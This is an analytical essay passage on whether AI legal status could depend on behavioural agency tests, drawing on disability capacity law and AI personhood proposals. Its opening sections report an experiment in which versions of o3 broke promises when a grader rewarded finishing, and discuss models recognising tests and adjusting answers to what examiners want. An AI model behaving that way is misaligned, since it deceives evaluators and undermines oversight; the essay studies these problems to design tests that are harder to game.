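| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap is more informative than the rates, because the documents may also have affected the rates by drawing attention to honesty. The tendency to side with the grader also rose over the run on a set of coding tasks. The models were not finished products, and Højmark and colleagues stress that a model may seek reward in some settings and not in others. But the experiment is direct evidence that a model's good behaviour can depend on what it believes an examiner wants.

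An official who tests a model for agency would also be a kind of grader. If a model had learned to please graders and could infer that this one rewarded steady preferences, it might present steady preferences, much as a patient might construct a preference to satisfy her physician. The model would really be pursuing a goal, but not the one the official had in mind. The test might therefore be right that the model is goal-directed but wrong about which goals it has.

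Reading a model's reasoning would not always reveal this. On tests for reward-seeking, two of the o3 versions mentioned graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts but acted to please them in 39 to 42%. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and act differently, as people can. According to *The Development of an Embedded Figures Test*, effort tests often look unlike ordinary psychological tests, so people who have read about them may spot them. The researchers tried to disguise their own effort test as an ordinary test of attention, but they didn't check whether this worked.

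### What developers stand to gain

Everitt and colleagues warn that an easily calculated score for goal-directedness could increase the risks from AI, because anyone who wants more autonomous agents could train for it directly. They published their measure anyway because they think the value of a clear picture of the risk outweighs this danger, and because developers already have plenty of reasons to make models more goal-directed.

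Training for the score is gaming only if it raises the score without making the model more goal-directed. For example, a developer could train the model on block puzzles until it measures every block carefully, even if it is still careless on other tasks. A developer could also lower the score. In the tower example, extra training that improved the model only on the short ability tests might raise the simulated best tower from 18 cm to 19 cm. The score would then fall from 0.67 to 0.5, although the model would still build the same 17 cm tower.

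Companies might want their systems to rate high or low. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, note that people who believe an AI system is conscious may use it more for companionship, trust it more and tell it more about themselves. That belief would help a company that sells a companion app, but it could also lead to calls for AI rights, which could slow the release of new products. Under Mikeda's tiers, a high rating would also bring the company new obligations, so a system that calmly denies wanting anything would be cheaper.

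The same company could want its product to seem alive to customers and inert to regulators. If a legal status shifted liability from the company to the system, the company would have another reason to want a high score. Assessors can't tell from an unusually high or low score alone whether somebody has gamed the test, so they also need to know what the developer would gain from that score.

### Making a test harder to game

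Mikeda reports that Andrews would address gaming by looking for clusters of markers from independent sources. If a system without the property has an independent 20% chance of showing each of five markers, it will show all five about 3 times in 10,000. But if a single cause, such as training on human text, produces all five, the probability of seeing them together could be close to 20%. Mikeda argues that mimicking one dimension doesn't automatically produce coherent evidence on the others. That is true of a crude imitation, but human writing describes people who have feelings, memories and plans, so a good imitation would probably include all three. A survey of a model's feelings, an interview about its plans and a conversation about its memories all produce text, so they count as much less than three independent sources.

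Unseen tasks, such as a legal case with changed facts or a new kind of puzzle, work well against memorised answers. But keeping the tasks secret creates a legal difficulty, because a person who loses a right must be able to challenge the test. Examiners could publish the types of task and the scoring rules in advance, generate the actual tasks on the day, and release them afterwards. This would preserve most of the benefit. Even unseen tasks would not stop a model that is good at working out what any examiner wants. Højmark and colleagues similarly argue that adding more varied tasks to training may fail to remove reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker can do well on the new tasks too.

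Internal evidence is harder to imitate by accident than behaviour is. Mikeda requires evidence about how a system works before the system can reach the higher thresholds, and would give behaviour alone little weight. Researchers have tried something similar with people, using an electrical brain response called the P300 to distinguish feigned from honest answers in a laboratory memory test. With AI systems, however, probes can decode information that a model doesn't use. Developers also control a model's internals as well as its behaviour, so a developer who knew which internal signs an assessor looked for could train for those too.

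Independent assessors would help with the incentives. Hospitals that admit incompetent defendants are a useful model because they can check someone else's result. Palo Alto University summarises a study in which one hospital screened new patients for feigning. The screening helped identify those who needed a fuller assessment, although only 486 of the 837 patients had adequate data. Someone assessing an AI would similarly need to test the version that customers use, since a developer could submit one trained differently. How assessors are paid also matters, as does whether they use common methods. Schwab and colleagues write that without agreed standards for physical evaluations, court cases can become "a battle of the experts" over the method instead of the claimant's abilities.

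Assessors could also adapt the experiment by Højmark and colleagues to the test for legal status. They would train one copy of a system on documents in which examiners reward signs of agency, and another on documents in which examiners penalise them, then give both copies the same test. If the results differed greatly, the score would mostly reflect what the system believed about its examiners, and nobody should base a legal status on it. If the results were similar, the system would be less likely to be adjusting its answers to what it believed examiners wanted. Assessors would need permission to retrain the system, which only the developer or a court could give for a private model. The method also can't detect an answer that the developer has trained in so firmly that the system gives it regardless of its beliefs about the examiner.

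## Whether legal status should depend on a behavioural test

Many disability campaigners would object to using a capacity test to decide who may run their own life, even if the test were accurate, consistent and impossible to game. They think it is wrong to make a basic right depend on passing any test, and on one reading an international treaty supports them.

### Article 12 and the case against functional tests

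Governments negotiated the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities between 2002 and 2006, and disability organisations took an unusually large part. Under Article 12, disabled people have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". Legal capacity includes both holding rights and being able to exercise them, which requires other people to treat a person's signature or refusal as valid. A man under guardianship may own a house but be legally unable to sell it.

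Article 12 doesn't settle whether anyone may decide for a disabled adult. According to *Article 12 CRPD* (2018), a chapter in an Oxford commentary on the treaty, negotiators left the text ambiguous so that they could agree on it. Many governments wanted to keep guardianship for exceptional cases, while a coalition of disability organisations wanted to end it. When ratifying the treaty, eight countries, including Canada, Australia and Norway, declared that they understood Article 12 to allow such arrangements.

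The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, sided with the campaigners in *General comment No. 1* (2014). General comments guide states but don't bind them. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Everyone has legal capacity, including the power to exercise their rights, simply by being human.
2. Mental capacity, meaning skill at making decisions, is something different. It varies between people and with their surroundings.
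3. A functional test takes away a person's legal capacity for a decision because their mental capacity seems too low.
4. Assessors apply such tests in a discriminatory way to disabled people.
5. Assessors also presume to know how another person's mind works, and the person loses a basic right if they fail.
6. Taking away legal capacity on these grounds is discrimination, which Article 12 forbids.
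7. States must therefore stop letting others decide for disabled adults, and give them support to decide for themselves.

The Committee rejects status and outcome tests too, so the test that the British Parliament chose as the fair alternative fails along with them.

Physicians often disagreed about the capacity of patients with mild Alzheimer's disease, which gives some support to the objection that other people's minds are hard to know. Such disagreement is a reason for better assessments and second opinions. A sufficiently accurate test would completely resolve this objection but not the charge of discrimination, so the argument must rest mostly on that charge.

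English law is open to the most direct form of that charge because a finding of incapacity requires a disorder as well as an inability to decide. Parliament could remove the disorder requirement. Some scholars argue that a purely functional test would treat everyone alike, since it would also cover a heart patient made delirious by medication or a man who is drunk.

*Article 12 CRPD* explains why these comparisons are unlikely to satisfy campaigners. The drunk man can make his own decisions again in the morning, but campaigners worry about years in an institution, forced psychiatric treatment and sterilisation, which very few non-disabled people face. Disabled people who rely on others for care also make more of their choices in front of somebody who might question those choices. Even a flawless test that everyone had to take would affect them far more than other people. In the review by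 Sessums and colleagues, patients with learning disabilities lacked capacity about 24 times as often as healthy older adults.

But an unequal effect isn't always unjust. An eyesight test for drivers excludes nearly everyone who is blind, and few people object, because seeing the road is essential to driving safely. So defenders of capacity tests need to show that the protection is worth the exclusion, and that nothing less drastic would provide it.

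### Deciding with support

The Committee's alternative is supported decision-making, in which people get whatever help they need to make their own choices. A woman might ask a friend to go through a contract with her, have her bank explain a loan in plain language, or communicate through gestures that only a few people understand. She may refuse support or change supporters at any time, and other people can challenge a supporter who ignores her wishes. She can also write instructions for the future and choose when they take effect, so the timing doesn't depend on a doctor finding her incapable.

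English law also requires help with making decisions, but it allows a finding of incapacity if that help fails, which the Committee's system never does. If nobody can work out what a person wants after significant efforts, the Committee's system requires others to act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than on their own view of the person's best interests.

During the negotiations, the chair asked whether 100% support was just substitute decision-making under another name. The campaigners' representative answered that 100% would become 99%, then 98%, and so on. That is a reasonable hope for someone who is learning to live independently, but not for someone in a permanent coma. Other people decide for that patient, whatever the law calls it. Before they do, they must judge that they can't determine what the patient wants, which is a minimal assessment of the ability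 to express a choice.

The case is harder when a patient's wishes are clear but rest on a false belief, as with the woman who refuses amputation because she expects her gangrenous feet to heal. Supporters could show her photographs, bring in a relative she trusts and wait for a better day. If she still refuses, the Committee would have doctors respect her choice even in a crisis, because people have a right to take risks and make mistakes. But she isn't knowingly taking a risk. She wants to keep both her feet and her life, and it is unclear which wish a doctor should follow. A functional test would at least distinguish her from Appelbaum's patient. The argument for keeping the test is strongest in cases like hers.

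Some supporters of universal legal capacity would allow intervention in emergencies, on grounds that mention neither disability nor mental ability. Flynn and Arstein-Kerslake would require a risk of "imminent and serious harm" to the person's life, health or safety, and a proportionate response. This would let a passer-by stop someone from jumping off a high building. But a woman who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds also faces imminent and serious harm. If doctors must respect her refusal, the proposal needs a way to distinguish her from a delirious patient who pulls out his drip. The obvious difference is that she can understand and weigh what she is refusing, and the proposal becomes an outcome test if it ignores that difference.

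Doctors in particular were unenthusiastic about the general comment, and several scholars and law reform bodies maintain that functional tests comply with Article 12. Martin and colleagues examined the record of the negotiations and found no government representative who explicitly called for abolishing substitute decision-making. Campaigners point out that negotiators removed a footnote that, in three languages, would have limited Article 12 to holding rights. Governments seem to have agreed on the wording while still disagreeing about guardianship, so the record doesn't settle the matter.

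Defenders also see the functional test as a protection, because it lets a court take away a person's right to make one decision, whereas older guardianship laws took away the right to make any. Some want to extend the test to psychiatric hospitals, so that a capable patient could refuse psychiatric drugs as freely as a capable heart patient can refuse surgery. Northern Ireland was the first place to pass a single law covering both kinds of treatment in this way.

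By 2018 no country had entirely abolished substitute decision-making. People with dementia, perhaps the main group affected in industrialised countries, seem to have been largely absent from the negotiations. Their absence matters because support that builds skills suits someone with a learning disability better than someone with a progressive disease. A reasonable compromise would be to remove the diagnostic requirement, provide as much support as possible, and keep the functional test for individual decisions that could do serious and lasting harm.

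### Capacity as a relationship

Other critics would keep the idea of capacity but treat it as relational, so that whether a patient can decide depends partly on how the doctor explains the treatment, who else is in the room, and how ill or frightened the patient is. A doctor who agreed would change the explanation and the surroundings before doubting the patient's capacity, and would let her bring her usual supporter to the interview. A patient who can follow the facts only when her daughter rephrases them would then pass the assessment, just as a short-sighted driver may take the eyesight test in glasses.

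The relational view therefore supports a different way of testing and need not lead to abolition. Its main difficulty is that a daughter who can explain a decision can also influence it. The Committee lists fear, aggression, threats, deception and manipulation as signs of undue influence, but a kind daughter with strong opinions might show none of them. An assessor could talk to the patient with and without her daughter, and check whether the patient's reasons fit what she has cared about in the past.

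### Losing a right and gaining one

A capacity test can take away a right that a patient already has. A test of AI agency would instead be used to grant rights, since an AI system has no legal capacity to lose, so the charge of discrimination doesn't directly apply to it. The Committee's argument doesn't directly support AI rights either, because it bases legal capacity on being human.

The doubt about judging minds from the outside does apply to AI, and is more serious there, because training on human text makes behaviour weaker evidence. The disability argument is also a problem for anyone who would base personhood on abilities alone. A newborn baby has rights but can understand or pursue very little. Someone who wants an ability test for AI therefore has to say either that babies have rights for a different reason or that the test is only one of several routes to legal status.

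### What the law says about AI

Legal systems generally distinguish subjects, which can hold rights and duties, from objects, which can't. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that AI systems counted as objects everywhere the law had addressed the question. If a chatbot or a self-driving car does harm, courts look for a responsible manufacturer, owner or user. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) describes the same position and notes that authorities in Australia, Britain, the United States and elsewhere refused to recognise an AI system called DABUS as an inventor because only a natural person can be one.

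Some American states have ruled out personhood for AI by statute, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws also deny personhood to animals and parts of the natural environment. They work like a status test, because they exclude any system for being an AI and contain no test that a sufficiently capable one could pass.

Legislators who want to change this can choose between two kinds of personhood. Alexander and colleagues call a corporation a fictional person, because the law creates it for a purpose and can dissolve it again. A human being is a non-fictional person. The law recognises her because of what she already is, and it may not withdraw her basic rights. In their view, a fictional person can't become a non-fictional one, however well it behaves.

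### Happy the elephant

A New York case shows that evidence of mental ability may matter little to a court. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights organisation, sought the release of Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, through habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention. It submitted statements from experts on elephants' intelligence and self-awareness. Happy had passed a test of self-recognition by touching a mark on her head that she could see only in a mirror.

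In 2022 the state's highest court ruled against Happy by five votes to two. The majority accepted that elephants are intelligent, but held that habeas corpus protects human beings because they are human, and that intelligence and autonomy don't determine who can use it. Under that reasoning, better experiments on elephants' minds would not have changed the result. The dissenting judges gave weight to the evidence about Happy's mind.

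The majority also connected personhood with the ability to bear duties. *Legal Personhood*, a series of essays about AI and American law, quotes the court as saying that animals can be held to legal obligations "neither individually nor collectively". The word "collectively" allows babies to count as persons, because they belong to a species whose members can usually bear duties even though babies can't. An AI system can't qualify through its species, but it might be able to keep a contract or pay damages, and some proposals for AI personhood start from that possibility.

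### Testing for one right at a time

Lawyers often describe legal personhood as a bundle of separate rights and duties. *Legal Personhood* proposes that an AI system should be able to claim a single right by proving three things in court. Take free speech, which comes with a duty not to libel people:

- The system can understand the right and exercise it by its own choice.
- It can understand the duty not to libel people and keep to it.
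- The court can impose consequences if it breaks that duty.

The required consequences make a system's rights depend partly on its hardware. A court could easily seize a model that exists on one server, so it might qualify for quite broad rights. If the model gained the ability to copy itself across a network, it could lose some of them. A system might even give up the ability to copy itself to gain more rights.

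Judging one right at a time is sensible for the same reasons that doctors judge one decision at a time. But the essays define capacity too loosely, because they count a system as having the capacity to understand a duty if some physically possible and legal series of actions would lead it to understand. Taken literally, this definition gives a toddler the capacity to sign a mortgage, because the toddler could legally go to school and learn to understand one. A doctor assesses what a patient can do now, or with help that is available.

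The proposal also relies on *Cruzan*, a 1990 Supreme Court case about Nancy Cruzan, who was in a persistent vegetative state and could not make an informed and voluntary choice to refuse treatment. But she was a legal person throughout the case. The ruling is evidence that someone may need certain abilities to exercise a right personally, but not that they need them to be a legal person.

### Personhood built on agency and self-awareness

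In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) proposes three necessary conditions for being a person in the philosophical sense: agency, theory of mind and self-awareness. A system has agency to the extent that it adapts its behaviour robustly, across a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. It has a theory of mind if it can form beliefs about what others believe, and it must be able to use this ability to communicate. Self-awareness includes knowing facts about oneself and one's situation, learning about oneself by introspection, and reflecting on one's values in a way that can change them.

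Ward found the evidence on the language models of the time inconclusive. The models beat people on some theory-of-mind tasks, but their results depended heavily on how the tasks were worded. After training on risky choices, models could describe themselves as risk-takers, although the training data never mentioned this tendency. Ward knew of no experiments on whether a model can reflect on its goals and change them. A system that clearly failed one of Ward's tests would not be a person, but passing them all might not be enough, because having a body and a continuing identity could also matter.

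Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, start from John Rawls's view that full members of society have two moral powers. One is a sense of justice, roughly the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of a good life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, so an AI system without feelings could in principle be a person.

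Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think current AI systems have these two powers or that future ones will acquire them spontaneously, but they think developers may soon be able to build them in deliberately. Artificial persons would then have valid claims on others, though not the same claims as humans, because the two differ so much in what keeps them in existence and why they cooperate. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar want researchers to track how close AI systems are to acquiring the powers.

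This approach doesn't require philosophers to agree about consciousness, which they may never do, but it still faces the problem of measurement. A system trained to have a sense of justice would say and do the same things as one trained to imitate it, at least in the situations covered by the training. Rawls's account also has a well-known difficulty with people whose intellectual disabilities are so severe that they lack the two powers. The Committee's view that legal capacity comes with being human is meant to protect these people.

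### Status as a tool for solving problems

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, reject the search for abilities that would make an AI system a person. They argue that societies confer personhood, and should give particular rights and duties to particular systems where this is useful. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it later causes harm, there may be nobody to sue. A court could treat the agent as maritime law treats a ship, which officials can arrest and sell to pay a claim when its owner is out of reach. They also cite New Zealand's Whanganui River, which became a legal person in 2017 without anyone having to show that it was conscious.

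Alexander and colleagues read both precedents differently. On their reading, suing a ship is a way to reach its absent owners and doesn't make the ship responsible for anything, and the legal person in the river's case is really an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river. If they are right, the precedents don't fit an agent with no people behind it. Leibo and colleagues could reply that this is why the law needs something new. But if legislators gave courts the power, a court that only wanted to compensate a victim could seize the agent's money without calling the agent a person.

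Brensing would use ordinary company law. An AI system would run the daily business of an operating company. A holding company controlled by a human would own that company, bear ultimate liability, and be able to veto decisions or shut the system down. Violations of human rights or criminal law would automatically suspend the arrangement. A pilot in Cyprus is under development.

Brensing takes no position on whether AI systems are conscious, but intends the scheme for systems with certain abilities. The 11 markers include pursuing goals autonomously, making long-term plans and keeping track of one's own limitations. It is not obvious why the scheme needs these markers, because the legal person is a company, which is equally valid whether a highly capable AI system or a simple spreadsheet makes its decisions.

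### Refusing personhood

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, argues that most legal systems could give AI systems legal personality, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. The practical case for granting it is to ensure that somebody is liable, but an AI person may have no money to pay damages. If a self-driving car were a legal person with £10,000 and caused £1 million of injuries, the victim could recover only 1% of that from the car, and the manufacturer could deny liability for the rest. Chesterman would rather impose strict duties of oversight on the people involved and require them to have insurance or other financial security. Chesterman also thinks the moral case for personality fails at present, because systems that seem human may only be simulating the qualities that matter.

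One proposal has already failed because of that worry about liability. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. According to *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, hundreds of experts signed an open letter condemning the idea, and later EU proposals dropped it. Brensing's holding company is partly meant to avoid the same objection by keeping a human-controlled body liable.

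*Tool or Colleague?* also criticises the use of Dennett's intentional stance in arguments for personhood. It objects that legal writers first treat a program as if it had goals, because this helps to predict what it will do, and then treat those goals as a fact that the law must respect. On Dennett's own account, the difference between being predictable in this way and having goals is smaller than the essay suggests, but the essay is right that the argument still lacks a step from having goals to being owed respect. We can predict a chess engine very well by assuming that it wants to win, yet we owe it nothing. Dennett evidently saw no conflict between the two, and later called for harsh penalties for companies that make "counterfeit digital people".

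### Which positions need an agency test

| Position | What legal status would depend on | Need for a reliable agency test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Legal Personhood* | Abilities relevant to one right, and being within a court's reach | Yes, for each right |
| Ward's conditions, if adopted as law | Agency, theory of mind and self-awareness | Yes, along with tests of the other two |
| Howells-Whitaker and Lazar | The two moral powers | Yes, and one that covers more than pursuing a goal |
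| Alexander and colleagues, on recognising future AI persons | Being an advanced, distinct and sufficiently human-like individual | Yes, in some form |
| Brensing | Signs of autonomy, within a company under human control | Only a rough one |
| Leibo and colleagues | Whether the status solves a problem | Not for the status itself |
| Chesterman, for the present | Keeping humans accountable | No |
| Idaho, North Dakota and Utah | Not being an AI system | No |

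The harder it would be to undo a mistaken grant of legal status, the better the test needs to be. Alexander and colleagues tentatively favour recognising some future human-like systems as non-fictional persons, because treating them as objects could make the law inconsistent, for instance if people wanted to marry their robots or leave them money. Such persons would have rights that no government could later withdraw. Under Brensing's proposal, by contrast, the holding company could close the business if assessors overrated a system. No existing measure of goal-directedness is nearly good enough for an irrevocable decision, and even a perfect one would leave out the moral powers and self-awareness that these accounts require.

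A legal system can refuse AI systems personhood without testing for agency only if the refusal is unconditional. Chesterman's reasons for refusing are about present conditions, and someone who would reconsider once AI systems developed real moral worth needs a way to tell when that has happened. The state laws avoid this problem because they refuse personhood regardless of new evidence.

A court that takes the pragmatic view may still need a behavioural test to choose a sanction. To compensate a victim, it only has to find the AI agent's money, but a fine will deter the agent from causing more harm only if the agent responds to the threat of losing that money. Researchers could check this with the method of Kenton and colleagues, by changing the penalty, giving the agent a chance to learn about the change, and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Fines would do little to deter an agent that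 carried on regardless, and the court would do better to shut it down or pursue the people who built it. This test is much easier than a test of agency in general because it covers only one kind of consequence and one kind of behaviour. A court could also repeat it whenever the agent's software changed.
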